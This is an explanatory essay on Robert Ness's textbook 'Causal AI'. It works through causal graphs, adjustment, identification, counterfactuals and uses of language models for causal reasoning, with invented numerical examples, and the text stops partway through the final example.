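# Robert Osazuwa Ness's book "Causal AI": contents, aims and reception

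## What the book is and why it argues for explicit causal models

Robert Osazuwa Ness's *Causal AI* (2025) is a 520-page textbook on causal inference, the study of how to work out what causes what, and by how much. Ness wrote it for data scientists and machine learning engineers, and he teaches largely through Python code. He argues that people who build machine learning systems should state their assumptions about cause and effect explicitly in the model, because they can't answer some of the questions they care about from data alone.

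Ness has a PhD in statistics from Purdue University and is a senior researcher at Microsoft Research. He founded Altdeep, a site where he teaches machine learning to professionals, and he contributes to DoWhy, an open-source Python library that estimates causal effects from a causal diagram the user supplies.

Manning, a publisher of technical books, sold drafts of the book through its early-access programme before releasing the finished edition. TWIML AI's *AI Trends 2023* (2023), a February 2023 podcast episode with Ness, came with a link to the book under the title *Causal Machine Learning*. Manning's author page, *Robert Ness*, lists the final version's release date as January 2025, while O'Reilly's online library lists February and the distributor Simon & Schuster lists March 18.

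The 13 chapters fall into four parts. In part 1 Ness argues for causal AI and reviews probability. In part 2 he builds causal graphs, tests them and connects them to deep learning. Part 3, the longest, covers interventions and counterfactuals and ends with the question of when a causal query has an answer. Part 4 contains a workflow for estimating effects, a chapter on decisions and a chapter on large language models, the neural networks that generate text. Judging by the readings on the companion page, Altdeep's *Causal AI Book*, the chapter on decisions (chapter 12) covers causal decision theory, bandits (problems where an agent repeatedly picks among options with unknown payoffs) and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns a strategy from rewards.

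### Why Ness wrote it

Ness first got the idea for *Causal AI* from *The Book of Why*, a popular account of causal inference by the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the mathematics writer Dana Mackenzie. In one short passage, a robot wakes its owner by vacuuming and has to understand why the owner is upset before it can behave better. Ness said on the Super Data Science Podcast episode *Causal AI, with Dr. Robert Usazuwa Ness* (2025) that he liked the example and then thought, more or less, "and what else?" He wanted a book that treated the robot as an engineering problem, with working algorithms in PyTorch, a standard deep learning library.

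Ness's other motive for writing the book was irritation. In the welcome note to Manning's early-access edition of *Causal AI*, he writes that technology companies had hired economists to handle causal questions, so newcomers met the subject as a "laundry list" of statistical and econometric methods. Learning them one by one felt Sisyphean even to him, with a statistics doctorate and years of work on causal inference. He was more surprised that practitioners weren't connecting any of it to probabilistic machine learning, where he had started out.

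Causal models have long been connected to Bayesian networks, which are graphs whose arrows record how the probability of each variable depends on others. If the arrows are read as causes, the network becomes a causal model. Pearl was a major contributor to the theory of both. Ness thinks the field drifted away from such models partly because they handled unmeasured variables badly, and he thinks that obstacle has gone. Modern tools such as Pyro handle these variables fairly well. Pyro is a PyTorch extension for writing probabilistic programs, which are code that describes how data are randomly generated. The library uses this code to infer the unknown quantities.

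Ness calls the book's approach "opinionated" on the Altdeep page and refers readers who would prefer econometrics or social science to other textbooks.

### Causal graphs and the three levels of question

A causal graph, usually abbreviated DAG (for directed acyclic graph), is a diagram of variables joined by arrows that run from cause to effect, with no loops. A confounder is a common cause of two variables, which makes them correlate even if neither affects the other. In Ness's example, people who take an exercise supplement may also go to the same gym, follow the same diet and listen to the same workout podcasts, so they may well build more muscle than other people even if the supplement is useless.

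Pearl sorts questions about such systems into three levels, which together make up the causal hierarchy. Ness explains them with a vaccine:

- Association: do vaccinated people in the records fall ill less often? In symbols this is P(ill | vaccinated), a matter of ordinary statistics.
- Intervention: if I take the vaccine, will I get sick? This is P(ill | do(vaccinated)), where "do" means setting a variable from outside, as an experimenter would, instead of observing the value it happened to take.
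- Counterfactual: I did not take the vaccine and I got sick, so would I have stayed well with it? The hypothetical is the same as before, but now there are two known facts about this particular case, and the hypothetical contradicts one of them.

A counterfactual question can remain open even after the intervention question has been answered. In an invented example, a large, perfectly run trial finds that 40 percent of unvaccinated people fall ill and 10 percent of vaccinated people do. This answers the intervention question, but it doesn't determine how many of the 40 in every 100 people who would fall ill without the vaccine would be saved by it. If the 10 who fall ill despite vaccination all belong to that group, the vaccine saves 30 of the 40, or 75 percent. If the vaccine itself made those 10 ill and they would otherwise have been fine, it saves all 40. The trial results are consistent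 with both cases and everything in between. An analyst who assumes that the vaccine never makes a healthy person ill gets exactly 75 percent from the same data. Ness mentions this type of assumption, that an effect only ever runs in one direction, as something a counterfactual can require in addition to a graph.

The example illustrates a general theorem. Ness summarized it on the Causal Bandits Podcast, in *Causal Models, Biology, Generative AI & RL* (2024), saying that answering a question at one level of the hierarchy requires assumptions at the same level. A causal graph may be enough to answer a question about an intervention, but a counterfactual question typically requires something like a structural causal model, which adds to the graph a function that computes each variable from its direct causes and an unobserved noise term.

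### The argument for writing assumptions down

Chapter 1, *Why causal AI*, opens by asking the reader to imagine working at Netflix and trying to reduce the rate at which subscribers leave. The reader needs to know what causes them to leave and, if the recommendation algorithm is one of the causes, how much a better one would help. Ness's case for causal models starts from the claim that such questions can remain unanswered however many rows of data the company collects.

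The supplement example shows why. Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that 60 percent of people who take it gain muscle, against 30 percent of people who don't. One explanation is that the supplement works and doubles the chance of gaining muscle. Another is that it does nothing, and takers gain muscle more often because more of them train hard. Suppose 70 percent of people who train hard gain muscle and 20 percent of everyone else do, with or without the supplement. If 80 percent of takers train hard but only 20 percent of non-takers do, then 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 20 = 60 percent of takers gain muscle, and 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 20 = 30 percent of non-takers do. Even a hundred million rows recording who took the supplement and who gained muscle would look the same under either explanation.

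One solution is to record another variable. Ness stresses that analysts often need data on a wider range of variables, and that more of the same data won't substitute for it. If the data include training and the supplement is inert, hard trainers will gain muscle at the same 70 percent rate whether they take it or not. But the supplement might instead give people the energy to train hard. It would then raise the chance of gaining muscle from 30 to 60 percent by way of training, and comparing only people who train equally hard would hide that effect. The table with all three columns is identical in both cases, so deciding which way the arrow between supplement and training points takes knowledge from outside the table, such as which habit came first.

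Analysts therefore have to add assumptions to the data. Ness recalls a professor telling him that no statistical method will simply remove the bias from a dataset, and that the only remedy is to model the bias, using assumptions that come from the analyst. Pearl and Mackenzie go further in *The Book of Why*, arguing that a deep learning system with only passively collected data and no causal model will never be able to answer questions about interventions.

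None of this yet shows that the assumptions should be explicit. Here the argument is that the analyst makes them either way. Anyone who reports the 30-point gap as the effect of the supplement has assumed that there is no confounder, whether or not they noticed doing so. Machine learning engineers already live with this under the name of inductive bias, meaning the assumptions that lead a learning system to prefer some conclusions over others given the same data. An image network, for instance, may have a design that treats a shape as the same shape wherever it appears in the picture. Ness regards causal assumptions as more of the same, and the benefit he sees in stating them is that theory can then get a grip. An analyst with a graph and a list of measured variables can check whether a given question has an answer before estimating anything, a step known as identification. If it does not,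 the analyst knows to go and find another variable or defend another assumption. The same theory gives some idea of whether a result will hold up in a new setting. (The estimating itself Ness is content to leave largely to software libraries.)

This seems right to me as far as the logic goes, though it doesn't make the assumptions true.

 

In the first chapter, Ness promises four gains from this approach: better data science; better attribution, credit assignment and root-cause analysis (finding which of several causes produced an outcome, as when engineers trace a data breach through network logs); models that are more robust, decomposable and explainable; and fairer AI. Manning's *Introduction to causal AI*, an earlier draft of the chapter, had no separate heading for attribution.

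### Underspecification

The evidence most relevant to robustness and fairness comes from the chapter's key reference, *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020). The paper calls a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many different models that score equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. These models can behave very differently in use, though engineers tend to treat them as interchangeable.

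An epidemic is the simplest case. In the standard textbook model, infected people pass on the disease at a daily rate β and stay infectious for D days on average. Early on, while nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give growth of 0.2 a day and fit the early counts equally well. But about 30 percent of the population is ill at the peak under the first pair, and less than 5 percent under the second. Epidemiologists use outside knowledge, such as the course of the infection in patients, to narrow down D.

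D'Amour and colleagues then looked for the same thing in deep learning. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed, the arbitrary number that determines the random parts of training. On the standard test, the copies averaged 75.9 percent accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the average fell to 19.7 percent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the standard test did little to predict its accuracy on the pixelated images. Ten near-identical models for detecting diabetic eye disease also differed more from one another on photographs from a type of camera absent from their training data.

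The fairness results show the same pattern. The team trained 100 versions of a language system to work out whom a pronoun refers to, and all scored between 96.0 and 96.5 percent. But the correlation between a version's gender associations for professions and the actual share of women in those professions ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

This supports Ness's premise that performance on familiar data doesn't determine what a model has learned, so something else must. It gives weaker support to his remedy. D'Amour and colleagues call for stress tests and for ways of steering training towards credible inductive biases. A causal graph is one candidate for the latter, but they did not test whether adding one helps. Scale alone also improved results a good deal. A larger image model with far more training data averaged 55.5 percent on the pixelated pictures, and its copies varied less there, although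 they varied more than the smaller model's on images with altered contrast. These systems date from 2020 or earlier, so the exact figures are a poor guide to current ones.

### What a causal model costs

Ness acknowledged on the Super Data Science Podcast that deep learning is really good at "brute forcing" its way through a lot of problems with a lot of data. He recommended looking for the questions that more data or a cleverer architecture cannot answer. He also doesn't present causal models as a replacement for experiments. A randomised trial is the gold standard because it needs few causal assumptions. A causal model lets an analyst simulate the trial, but the analyst must supply those assumptions. Ness says "it's not a free lunch here", because the simulation shows only what would happen if the assumptions were true. If the analyst draws the arrow between supplement and training backwards,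 for example, the software will return a precise but wrong answer.

His more damaging concession, to my eye at least the one that practitioners should think about longest, concerns decisions.

 

On the Causal Bandits Podcast, Ness pointed out that people often need only to know which action is best, and that a wrong estimate can still rank the right action first. If an action would really bring in 100 on average but is estimated from the records at 80, the error doesn't change the decision as long as the action ranks first either way. Ness thinks this is often the case, though he has no measure of how often.

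Choosing actions from past records alone can fail. Pearl and Mackenzie's *AI Can't Reason Why* (2018) describes a fictional drugstore where a pricing program finds that past changes in the price of toothpaste had no effect on sales, recommends an increase, and drives customers away. The records were misleading because the old manager had changed prices only when competitors did, and more of the same records would not have helped. Ness warns his colleagues against relying on made-up examples like this. He says a toy problem on which a standard method fails is enough for a publication but won't persuade anyone whose standard method works. To persuade them, researchers have to find valuable practical problems that people cannot solve without a causal model, which takes a lot of domain knowledge and which academic incentives do little to reward.

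## How the book computes effects and counterfactuals

Ness's main worked example is an online role-playing game, which he introduces in chapter 7, *Interventions and causal effects*. The game offers side quests, optional missions away from the main story, and makes money when players buy virtual items. The company wants to know whether side quests make players spend more, in which case it would steer players towards them. But many players belong to guilds, whose members go on quests together and pool their resources. Guild membership affects both how many side quests a player does and how much the player spends, so it is a confounder.

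Suppose the company has records for 1,000 players. The figures are illustrative.

| | Many side quests | Few side quests |
|---|---|---|
| Guild members | 400 players, average $60 | 100 players, average $70 |
| Non-members | 100 players, average $20 | 400 players, average $30 |
| Everyone | 500 players, average $52 | 500 players, average $38 |

Among guild members, players who do many side quests spend $10 less on average than those who do few, and the same is true among non-members. Across all players, however, those who do many spend $14 more on average, because guild members spend more in general and make up 80 percent of the players who do many side quests but only 20 percent of those who do few. An analyst who looked only at the overall averages would recommend more side quests.

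### The adjustment formula

To predict what would happen if the company set everyone's quest level, the analyst keeps the four averages in the table and changes the weights:

P(Y | do(x)) = Σ_g P(Y | x, g) P(g)

Here Y is spending, x is the quest level and g is guild membership. Half of all players are in a guild, so average spending would be 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 20 = $40 if everyone did many quests and 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 30 = $50 if everyone did few. The effect of side quests is therefore −$10. The raw averages use P(g | x) in place of P(g), which gives 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 20 = $52 for players who did many quests. P(g) is the right weight for an intervention because pushing players into side quests doesn't change who is in a guild.

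The formula assumes ignorability, which means that among players with the same guild status, those who do many quests don't differ systematically from those who do few in what they would spend at a given quest level. Under this assumption, the $70 spent by the 100 members who do few quests is a fair guide to what the other 400 members would spend if they did few.

Analysts can also adjust for too many variables. *Identification and the causal hierarchy* (2023), an unsigned tutorial that shares its title with chapter 10 and uses the book's code, gives the example of education and income, which both raise the prestige of a person's job. Among people with equally prestigious jobs, those with little education tend to have high incomes, since something else has to account for the prestige. Adjusting for prestige therefore distorts the estimated effect of education. The tutorial criticises econometricians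 for routinely controlling for every relevant variable.

The sign also flips in the tutorial's simulated version of the game. Its parameters imply that players who do many side quests spend about $44 more on average, but that the adjusted effect is about −$32. This is an average over members, whose spending side quests lower by about $79, and non-members, whose spending they raise by about $14, so a company with those players should promote side quests to non-members only.

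### From question to estimate with DoWhy

DoWhy, part of the open-source project PyWhy, turns this reasoning into a sequence of steps. The analyst chooses a question, here the average effect of many side quests on spending, and then follows the four steps in PyWhy's *Tutorial on Causal Inference and its Connections to Machine Learning*: model, identify, estimate and refute.

The model is a graph with three arrows, from guild to quests, from guild to purchases and from quests to purchases. Analysts normally draw it from knowledge of the game, but causal discovery algorithms try to infer it from data. *Effect-Level Validation for Causal Discovery* (2026) applied such algorithms to real game records to study whether early competitive play keeps players coming back. Many of the graphs that fitted the data statistically didn't allow a single answer to that question once the researchers imposed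 minimal constraints on timing and meaning.

The next step is identification, in which DoWhy searches the graph for a formula that computes the answer from the available data, and prints the assumptions behind it. For the game, it returns the adjustment formula and the assumption that quests and purchases have no common cause besides guild membership. More general software applies the do-calculus, Pearl's three rules for rewriting expressions that contain "do". One rule lets an analyst replace an intervention with an ordinary observation if the graph meets certain conditions. The algorithms built on these rules are complete, meaning they will find a formula for any effect that can be identified from the graph alone.

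The analyst chooses a statistical method only after that. A regression on these players gives spending = 30 + 40 (guild) − 10 (many quests), with each variable in brackets equal to 1 if true and 0 if not. Propensity weighting instead counts each player in inverse proportion to how common their quest level is among players with the same guild status. The 400 members who do many quests get a weight of 1.25 each and the 100 non-members who do many get a weight of 5, so each group counts as 500 players and their weighted average spending is again $40. With many variables and few players in some groups, the methods can give different estimates. Ness suggests switching between them to see which gives more stable results.

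Refutation means rerunning the analysis with something changed. *Causal Inference with DoWhy* did this for a job-training programme estimated to raise earnings by about $1,620. When a placebo replaced the training, the estimated effect fell to $62. The estimate changed little when a random common cause was added ($1,676) or a fifth of the data was removed ($1,728). The tutorial concludes that refutation can falsify a result but never confirm it.

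A bad estimate can pass all three of these tests. An analyst who ignores guilds and reports +$14 will find that random quest labels have no effect, that adding a random variable changes nothing and that 800 players show much the same gap as 1,000. The more useful test here is to calculate how strong an unrecorded confounder would need to be to overturn the result. In a simple case like this one, the bias equals the confounder's effect on spending multiplied by the difference in how common it is in the two groups. For guild membership that is $40 × (0.8 − 0.2) = $24, exactly the difference between +$14 and −$10. Similarly, an unrecorded trait that adds $20 to spending could explain the whole adjusted estimate of −$10 if, among players with the same guild status, it were 50 percentage points more common in those who do few quests. The analyst has to judge whether such a trait is plausible from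 knowledge of the players, because the software can't determine this.

### When identification fails

Suppose the company never recorded guild membership. The data on quests and purchases would then fit an effect of −$10 and an effect of +$14 equally well. The tutorial uses y0, a Python library that tests whether an effect is identifiable, to check this case, and the result is False. On the Super Data Science Podcast, Ness advises looking for another variable. The obvious candidate is guild membership, which the company might be able to collect with a survey. Otherwise, it can look for an instrument or a mediator.

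An instrument is a variable that affects how many side quests players do, affects their purchases only through those quests, and shares no causes with the purchases. A banner advertising side quests to a random half of players would probably qualify. Suppose 60 percent of players who see the banner do many quests, compared with 40 percent of the others, and those who see it spend $44 on average, compared with $46 for the others. The banner increased the share of players doing many quests by 20 percentage points and lowered average spending by $2, so the effect of doing many quests is −2 / 0.2 = −$10 per player. This calculation needs an assumption that isn't in the graph. If the effect varies between players, the result applies only to those the banner persuaded to do many quests, and only if it discouraged nobody from doing them.

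Roblox faced this problem in practice when it studied whether using its Avatar Shop leads people to spend more hours on the platform (*Causal Inference Using Instrumental Variables*, 2021). It considered tracking users over time and matching shop users with similar non-users, but warned that unobserved factors affecting both shop use and hours can make either method fail, even when analysts apply it correctly.

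A mediator lies on the path from cause to effect. The tutorial uses the virtual items that players win on side quests. Suppose 75 percent of players who do many quests win a rare item, against 25 percent of players who do few, and that winners then buy less:

| | Won the item | Did not win it |
|---|---|---|
| Many side quests | $47 | $67 |
| Few side quests | $23 | $43 |

At either quest level, winners spend $20 less. Doing many quests raises the chance of winning by 50 percentage points, so the effect of side quests is 0.5 × (−20) = −$10. The analyst has recovered the right answer without knowing who is in a guild. In general this is the front-door formula:

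P(Y | do(x)) = Σ_m P(m | x) Σ_x′ P(Y | x′, m) P(x′)

Here m is the mediator and x′ runs over both quest levels. The formula requires that side quests affect purchases only through the item, and that guilds influence who wins it only by getting members to do more quests. A guild that shares its loot would violate the second condition, and such sharing seems plausible.

### The commodification of inference

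Ness builds the book on what he calls the "commodification of inference". In chapter 11, *Building a causal inference workflow*, he defines this as the way modern libraries let users run an inference algorithm without handling its statistical and computational details. Users can then focus on whether their causal assumptions suit the problem. Ness says on the podcast that by the time they reach estimation, they have "already done all the causal heavy lifting".

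This division of labour works well for the game when guild membership is recorded. Regression and weighting agree, and the errors that matter are in the graph. The division is harder to maintain for causal models with hidden variables. Chapter 11 applies the same idea to these models, using PyTorch to fit them. On the podcast, Ness said that unobserved confounders are "no longer an issue" for such models.

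If the game records only side quests and purchases, an analyst could write a Pyro program in which a hidden yes-or-no variable affects both, and fit it to the data. The fitted program might include a hidden group of keen questers who spend a lot, with side quests lowering spending by $10. But the same program fits equally well if the hidden variable does nothing and side quests raise spending by $14. Even if the purchases of players who do many quests formed two clusters, around $20 and $60, the cause could be a hidden group or side quests themselves making a player more likely to land in the higher cluster. Data from more players wouldn't help, because both versions predict exactly the same records. The software will still return a number, but it will depend on the priors, the form of the equations or even where the fitting started.

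The 2023 tutorial makes this point about the same game. In its example, an expert in probabilistic machine learning fits a latent-variable model (one with hidden variables) to data on quests and purchases, but the effect couldn't be identified from the graph even with infinite data.

So Ness's remark on the podcast is right about computation but too strong about confounding. Latent-variable models are useful once identification has been established. If the company also records who won the rare item, and the front-door conditions hold, every version of the hidden-guild model that matches the full data gives −$10. In chapter 10, *Identification and the causal hierarchy*, Ness himself says that engineers can use identification to learn when more data won't help.

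### What one player would have spent

All the effects so far are averages over players. A question about what one particular player would have done is a counterfactual, and Ness answers such questions with a structural causal model (SCM). In chapter 6, *Structural causal models*, Ness explains that a graph tells us what causes what, while an SCM also tells us how. For purchases in the game, the SCM's function could be:

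spending = 30 + 40 (guild) − 10 (many quests) + noise

The noise stands for everything else that affects a player's spending, such as income or a weakness for rare swords. Suppose a guild member did many quests and spent $75. How much would the same player have spent with few? In chapter 9, *The general counterfactual inference algorithm*, Ness uses three steps:

1. Abduction: infer the noise from what happened. The equation predicts 30 + 40 − 10 = $60 for this player, so the noise is 15.
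2. Action: change the cause. The analyst sets the quest level to few and leaves guild membership alone.
3. Prediction: recompute the outcome with the same noise, which gives 30 + 40 + 15 = $85.

Guild members who do few quests spend $70 on average. The estimate for this player is $15 higher because the player's actual spending is evidence that they spend unusually freely.

The answer depends on assuming that the same $15 carries over to the imagined case. Suppose instead that whatever makes players spend more than average when they do many quests makes them spend less than average, by the same amount, when they do few. This player would have spent 70 − 15 = $55. If the noise is symmetric around zero, the two models produce identical records and identical results in every experiment on side quests, so we can't use either kind of data to choose between $85 and $55, however much we collect.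 Ness acknowledges the problem in chapter 9, where he says that the algorithm needs an SCM and that differences between the analyst's SCM and the true one can make the answers inaccurate.

### When the noise is uncertain

Abduction was easy here because the player's exact spending determined the noise, but often many noise values fit the facts. *Typed Abstractions for Causal Probabilistic Programming* gives the example of a car that starts only if it has fuel and a working battery. It has fuel 80 percent of the time and a working battery 90 percent of the time. One day the car doesn't start, and the counterfactual question is whether it would have started with fuel.

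Without the evidence that the car failed to start, the answer would be 90 percent, the chance that the battery works. But the failure makes a dead battery more likely. The car fails to start in 28 percent of all cases. In 18 percent of all cases, it fails with a working battery because the fuel is missing, so the answer is 18/28, or about 64 percent. The program computes this by running two copies of the car with the same battery. It gives one copy fuel and conditions the other on not having started.

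Pyro can handle the game in much the same way. Suppose the company's log shows only that the guild member spent more than $70. The noise must then be above $10, but its exact value is unknown. The analyst writes the noise into the program as an explicit random draw and conditions on the recorded facts, and Pyro infers a distribution for the noise. One method in chapter 9 is variational inference, which searches a simple family of distributions for the closest match to the true answer. The analyst then uses `pyro.do` to set the quest level to few and runs the program many times, drawing the noise from the inferred distribution. If the noise was normal with a standard deviation of $20 before conditioning, the player would have spent at least $80, and about $93 on average. Variational inference may blur the $80 cutoff, adding approximation error to any error in the SCM.

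Pyro also lets an analyst set a variable and condition on its natural value in the same run. If the company limited everyone to few side quests, average spending would be $50. For the players who actually chose to do many, it would be 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 30 = $62, because most of them are guild members. This counterfactual about a group doesn't condition on what anyone spent, and for this graph the analyst can work it out without knowing the noise.

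### Would the viewer have watched anyway?

Counterfactuals that condition on the outcome are harder. On the podcast, Ness gives the example of a viewer who watched a show after seeing Netflix's promotion for it. Netflix wants to know whether the viewer would have watched without the promotion. The probability that the viewer would not have watched is called the probability of necessity.

As with the vaccine trial, even a perfect experiment leaves a range of answers. Suppose Netflix shows the promotion to a random half of viewers, and 40 percent of them watch, against 30 percent of the rest. If the promotion puts nobody off, it was necessary for 10 of every 40 viewers who watch after seeing it, a probability of 0.25. If it puts off everyone who would otherwise have watched, the probability is 1. The graph doesn't narrow the range, because it has the same arrow from promotion to watching in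 every case.

Netflix can get a single answer of 0.25 by assuming monotonicity, meaning that the promotion never puts anyone off. The 2023 tutorial discusses the same assumption for changes to Netflix's recommendations and gives a reason to doubt it, which is that people may cancel a subscription over an annoying redesign or too many marketing emails. *Counterfactual Identification Under Monotonicity Constraints* presents an algorithm that determines which counterfactuals can be identified from a graph with such assumptions marked on it. This extends the automation that Ness favours to questions that can't be answered from a plain graph, though someone still has to decide whether the assumptions are true.

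In *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks* (2024), Galhotra and Halpern instead get single values by assuming independence. Suppose, for example, that whether a viewer would watch with the promotion were independent of whether the same viewer would watch without it. The probability of necessity would then be 0.7, the share of viewers who don't watch without the promotion. Independence is hard to believe for a show with devoted fans, who would watch either way. But Netflix may not need a single value. If the promotion pays for itself when at least a fifth of the people who watched after seeing it did so because of it, the lower bound of 0.25 is enough to justify it.

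## What the book says about deep learning and language models

In the preface on Manning's site, Ness writes that he wanted to prove that deep learning and causal models "combine well to their mutual benefit". In chapter 5, *Connecting causality and deep learning*, he puts neural networks inside a causal graph and also uses causal reasoning to improve deep learning.

### When unlabelled data help

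The chapter's case study for the second approach is semi-supervised learning, in which a system learns from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Labels tend to be expensive, so engineers want to know in advance whether unlabelled examples will help. To answer this, Ness uses independence of mechanism, the assumption that the process generating a cause and the process turning that cause into its effect carry no information about each other.

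Suppose a clinic wants to predict whether patients will recover (the label) from whether they took a drug (the input). Here the input causes the label. The clinic has full records for 200 patients, and for another 10,000 it knows only who took the drug. From those 10,000 it can learn what share of patients took the drug, say 26 percent, but nothing about how often people who take it recover.

Now suppose the clinic wants to predict from a blood test whether patients have a disease. The disease turns the test positive, so the label causes the input. The clinic tested 100 ill people, of whom 90 were positive, and 100 healthy people, of whom 10 were. In that group, a positive result means a 90 percent chance of disease. The clinic then receives 10,000 unlabelled results from new patients, 26 percent of them positive. If a share s of these patients is ill, then 0.9s + 0.1(1 − s) = 0.26, so s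 = 0.2. The clinic can therefore use the unlabelled results to improve its prediction for these patients, whose chance of disease after a positive result is 0.9 × 0.2 / 0.26, or about 69 percent.

The companion page from Altdeep explains the asymmetry by adding the model's unknown parameters to the graph. The parameter θx belongs to the mechanism that produces the input X, and θy to the one that produces the label Y. If X causes Y, the graph is θx → X → Y ← θy. Because two arrows meet at Y, X carries no information about θy while Y is unobserved. If Y causes X, the graph is θy → Y → X ← θx, and X carries information about θy through Y. In the blood-test example, θy is the share of patients who are ill.

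Independence of mechanism can fail. For example, doctors who notice that a drug works will prescribe it more, so its popularity becomes evidence of its effect. Unlabelled data can also be useless when the label causes the input. If a blood test came back positive equally often in ill and healthy people, no number of results would reveal the share of people who are ill.

### Neural networks inside the graph

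For the other approach, Ness builds a causal model of images. An early draft of his first chapter, which Manning published, used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A reader's note, *Deep Learning on MNIST with causal model* (2024), describes a version that adds digits in printed fonts. Each image is labeled with its digit and whether it is handwritten.

Ness trains the chapter's image model with a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks. The decoder draws an image from its causes, including a vector Z of hidden numbers, and the encoder infers likely values of Z from an image. *Causal scene generation*, a tutorial from Ness's workshop Altdeep, explains that people specify the causes and effects, and the decoder handles the geometry.

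In a model like this, Z can represent whatever the labels leave out, such as the slant of the handwriting. An analyst could then infer Z from a picture of a 4, change the digit to 7, and have the decoder draw a 7 in the same style. These three steps are abduction, action and prediction, the same ones used to find one player's spending.

But Z isn't guaranteed to separate style from digit. The encoder may store part of the 4's shape in Z, and traces of it would then appear in the 7. Altdeep's reading list for the chapter includes a 2019 paper by Locatello and colleagues, who proved that unsupervised learning can't recover such hidden factors without strong inductive biases.

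### Language models as a source of causal knowledge

In all these examples, a person supplied the graph. In chapter 13, *Causality and large language models*, Ness considers getting it from a language model. A key reference for the chapter is *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (2023), by Emre Kıcıman, Ness, Amit Sharma and Chenhao Tan. They gave language models the names of two variables, without any data, and asked which caused the other. GPT-4 was right 97 percent of the time. It also scored 92 percent on counterfactual questions, about how a situation would have turned out if something had been different.

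Those scores come from a model from early 2023, and they don't show whether it was reasoning or recalling its training text. On the Super Data Science Podcast, Ness described the model as "a kind of causal knowledge base" that draws on correlations between words in that text. By that account, the 97 percent is largely recall. A model trained on text about mountains can identify whether altitude affects temperature or the reverse. Recall is useful to an analyst who wants a first draft of a graph on a well-studied subject, but less useful for a new game whose variables nobody has written about.

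The 92 percent is harder to attribute to memory, because a question can describe a situation that appears nowhere in the training text. Common knowledge may still be enough to answer it. For example, anyone can say what would probably have happened if a glass had fallen on stone instead of carpet. But working out that a guild member who spent $75 would have spent $85 with fewer side quests requires an equation and an inferred noise term. A high score on questions that common knowledge can answer is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would do on this kind of calculation.

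*Causality for Large Language Models* (Wu, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) was more sceptical, arguing that language models often capture spurious correlations, rooted in linguistic patterns and social stereotypes, rather than true causal relationships. A correct answer about a familiar pair doesn't show which of these a model has learned, since either could produce it. Ness said in an interview with Charrington, *Are LLMs Good at Causal Reasoning?*, that researchers need access to a model's weights, training data and architecture to answer such questions properly.

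The correct answers can also come from something other than text. *ScratchWorld* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) does this for world models, which are systems that predict how an environment will change. It runs projects written in Scratch, a beginners' programming language, to find out what happens next and what would have happened after a different action. Knowing what people usually write about a situation is little help if the program does something unusual.

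GPT-4's scores also suggest that Pearl and Mackenzie were wrong to predict, in their critique of AI, that deep learning on passive data alone could never answer questions about interventions. GPT-4 could say how taking up smoking affects a person's health, though nobody had given it an explicit causal model.

The theorem behind it still holds, because text contains more than passive data. It is full of reports of experiments and statements that one thing causes another, so training on it gave the model causal assumptions. Structural causal models remain useful where no such text exists. For example, a games company that never recorded guild membership still can't work out how side quests affect purchases from its records of the two, however capable the language model it uses.

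### Asking for a graph, code and a formula

Ness demonstrated the practical uses in a September 2023 talk, *LLMs and Causality*, whose headings closely match those of chapter 13. One use is choosing which variables matter to a causal question, which he calls the causal frame problem. In his example, Jake accidentally clicks on an open shared folder and starts a process that slows the office network. Ness asked ChatGPT how responsible Jake was. The response identified the click as the direct cause, then listed factors missing from the story, such as whether Jake had any training and why the folder had no warning.

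These are reasonable candidates for a graph. But the frame problem also involves deciding what to leave out, and ChatGPT gave little help with that. The book's subsection is titled "The causal frame problem and AI alignment", though Ness didn't discuss alignment in the talk.

Ness also asked ChatGPT for a graph of smoking and lung cancer. It suggested genetics, age, environmental exposure and other health behaviours as confounders, and lung damage as a mediator. It also suggested cigarette prices as an instrument, on the condition that they affect cancer only through smoking.

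The graph contains a mistake that the slides don't mention. ChatGPT called the four extra variables confounders but drew arrows from them only to lung cancer. To be confounders, they would also need arrows to smoking. With the graph as drawn, DoWhy would identify no variables to adjust for.

The DoWhy code had different problems. It did list the four variables as common causes, but its sample data had no columns for them, and it generated smoking and cancer as independent coin flips, so there was no effect to find. ChatGPT presented the data as a placeholder. More seriously, the code set DoWhy to proceed even if the effect was unidentifiable, which bypasses the check that much of Ness's case for graphs depends on. An experienced analyst would notice these problems, but Ness recommends the method partly for people who find drawing a graph daunting, and they are less likely to notice them.

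ChatGPT did better at turning a question into notation. Ness asked how likely it was that a user who cancelled Netflix after it removed some content would have stayed if the content had remained. ChatGPT wrote P(Y_{X=0} = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1), where X = 1 means that Netflix removed the content and Y = 1 that the user cancelled. This is the correct expression for the probability of necessity.

Then Ness asked for code to calculate that probability from data, and ChatGPT based its answer on this formula:

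[P(treatment and outcome) − P(no treatment and outcome)] / P(treatment and outcome)

Ness says this is "close to right", but only under strong assumptions that ChatGPT never stated. In the Netflix example, 40 percent of viewers watched after seeing the promotion and 30 percent watched without seeing it, so the right answer was 0.25, assuming the promotion put nobody off (monotonicity). If Netflix shows the promotion to a random half of viewers, the formula correctly gives (0.20 − 0.15) / 0.20 = 0.25. If Netflix shows it to a random fifth, the formula gives (0.08 − 0.24) / 0.08 = −2, which can't be a probability. So even with random assignment and monotonicity, the formula needs groups of equal size. A programmer who tested it on an evenly split experiment would not see the error.

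Ness concluded in 2023 that users "have to already know the theory pretty well" to apply such answers safely. He repeated the warning on the podcast in July 2025.

### A language model for each node

Ness is more interested in the reverse, using causality to build better generative models. He points out that developers often throw away structure in their training data, such as a code repository's history of changes or an illustration's layers, and that this structure is sometimes causal.

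Chapter 13 ends with a model for script writing, and Ness works through a version of it in the talk. In a three-act story, events in act 1 cause events in act 2, and both cause events in act 3. Ness used 21,000 vignettes about a king, a prince and a kingdom. The king might declare war or negotiate peace, the prince might lead the army or marry a foreigner, and the kingdom might prosper or fall into poverty.

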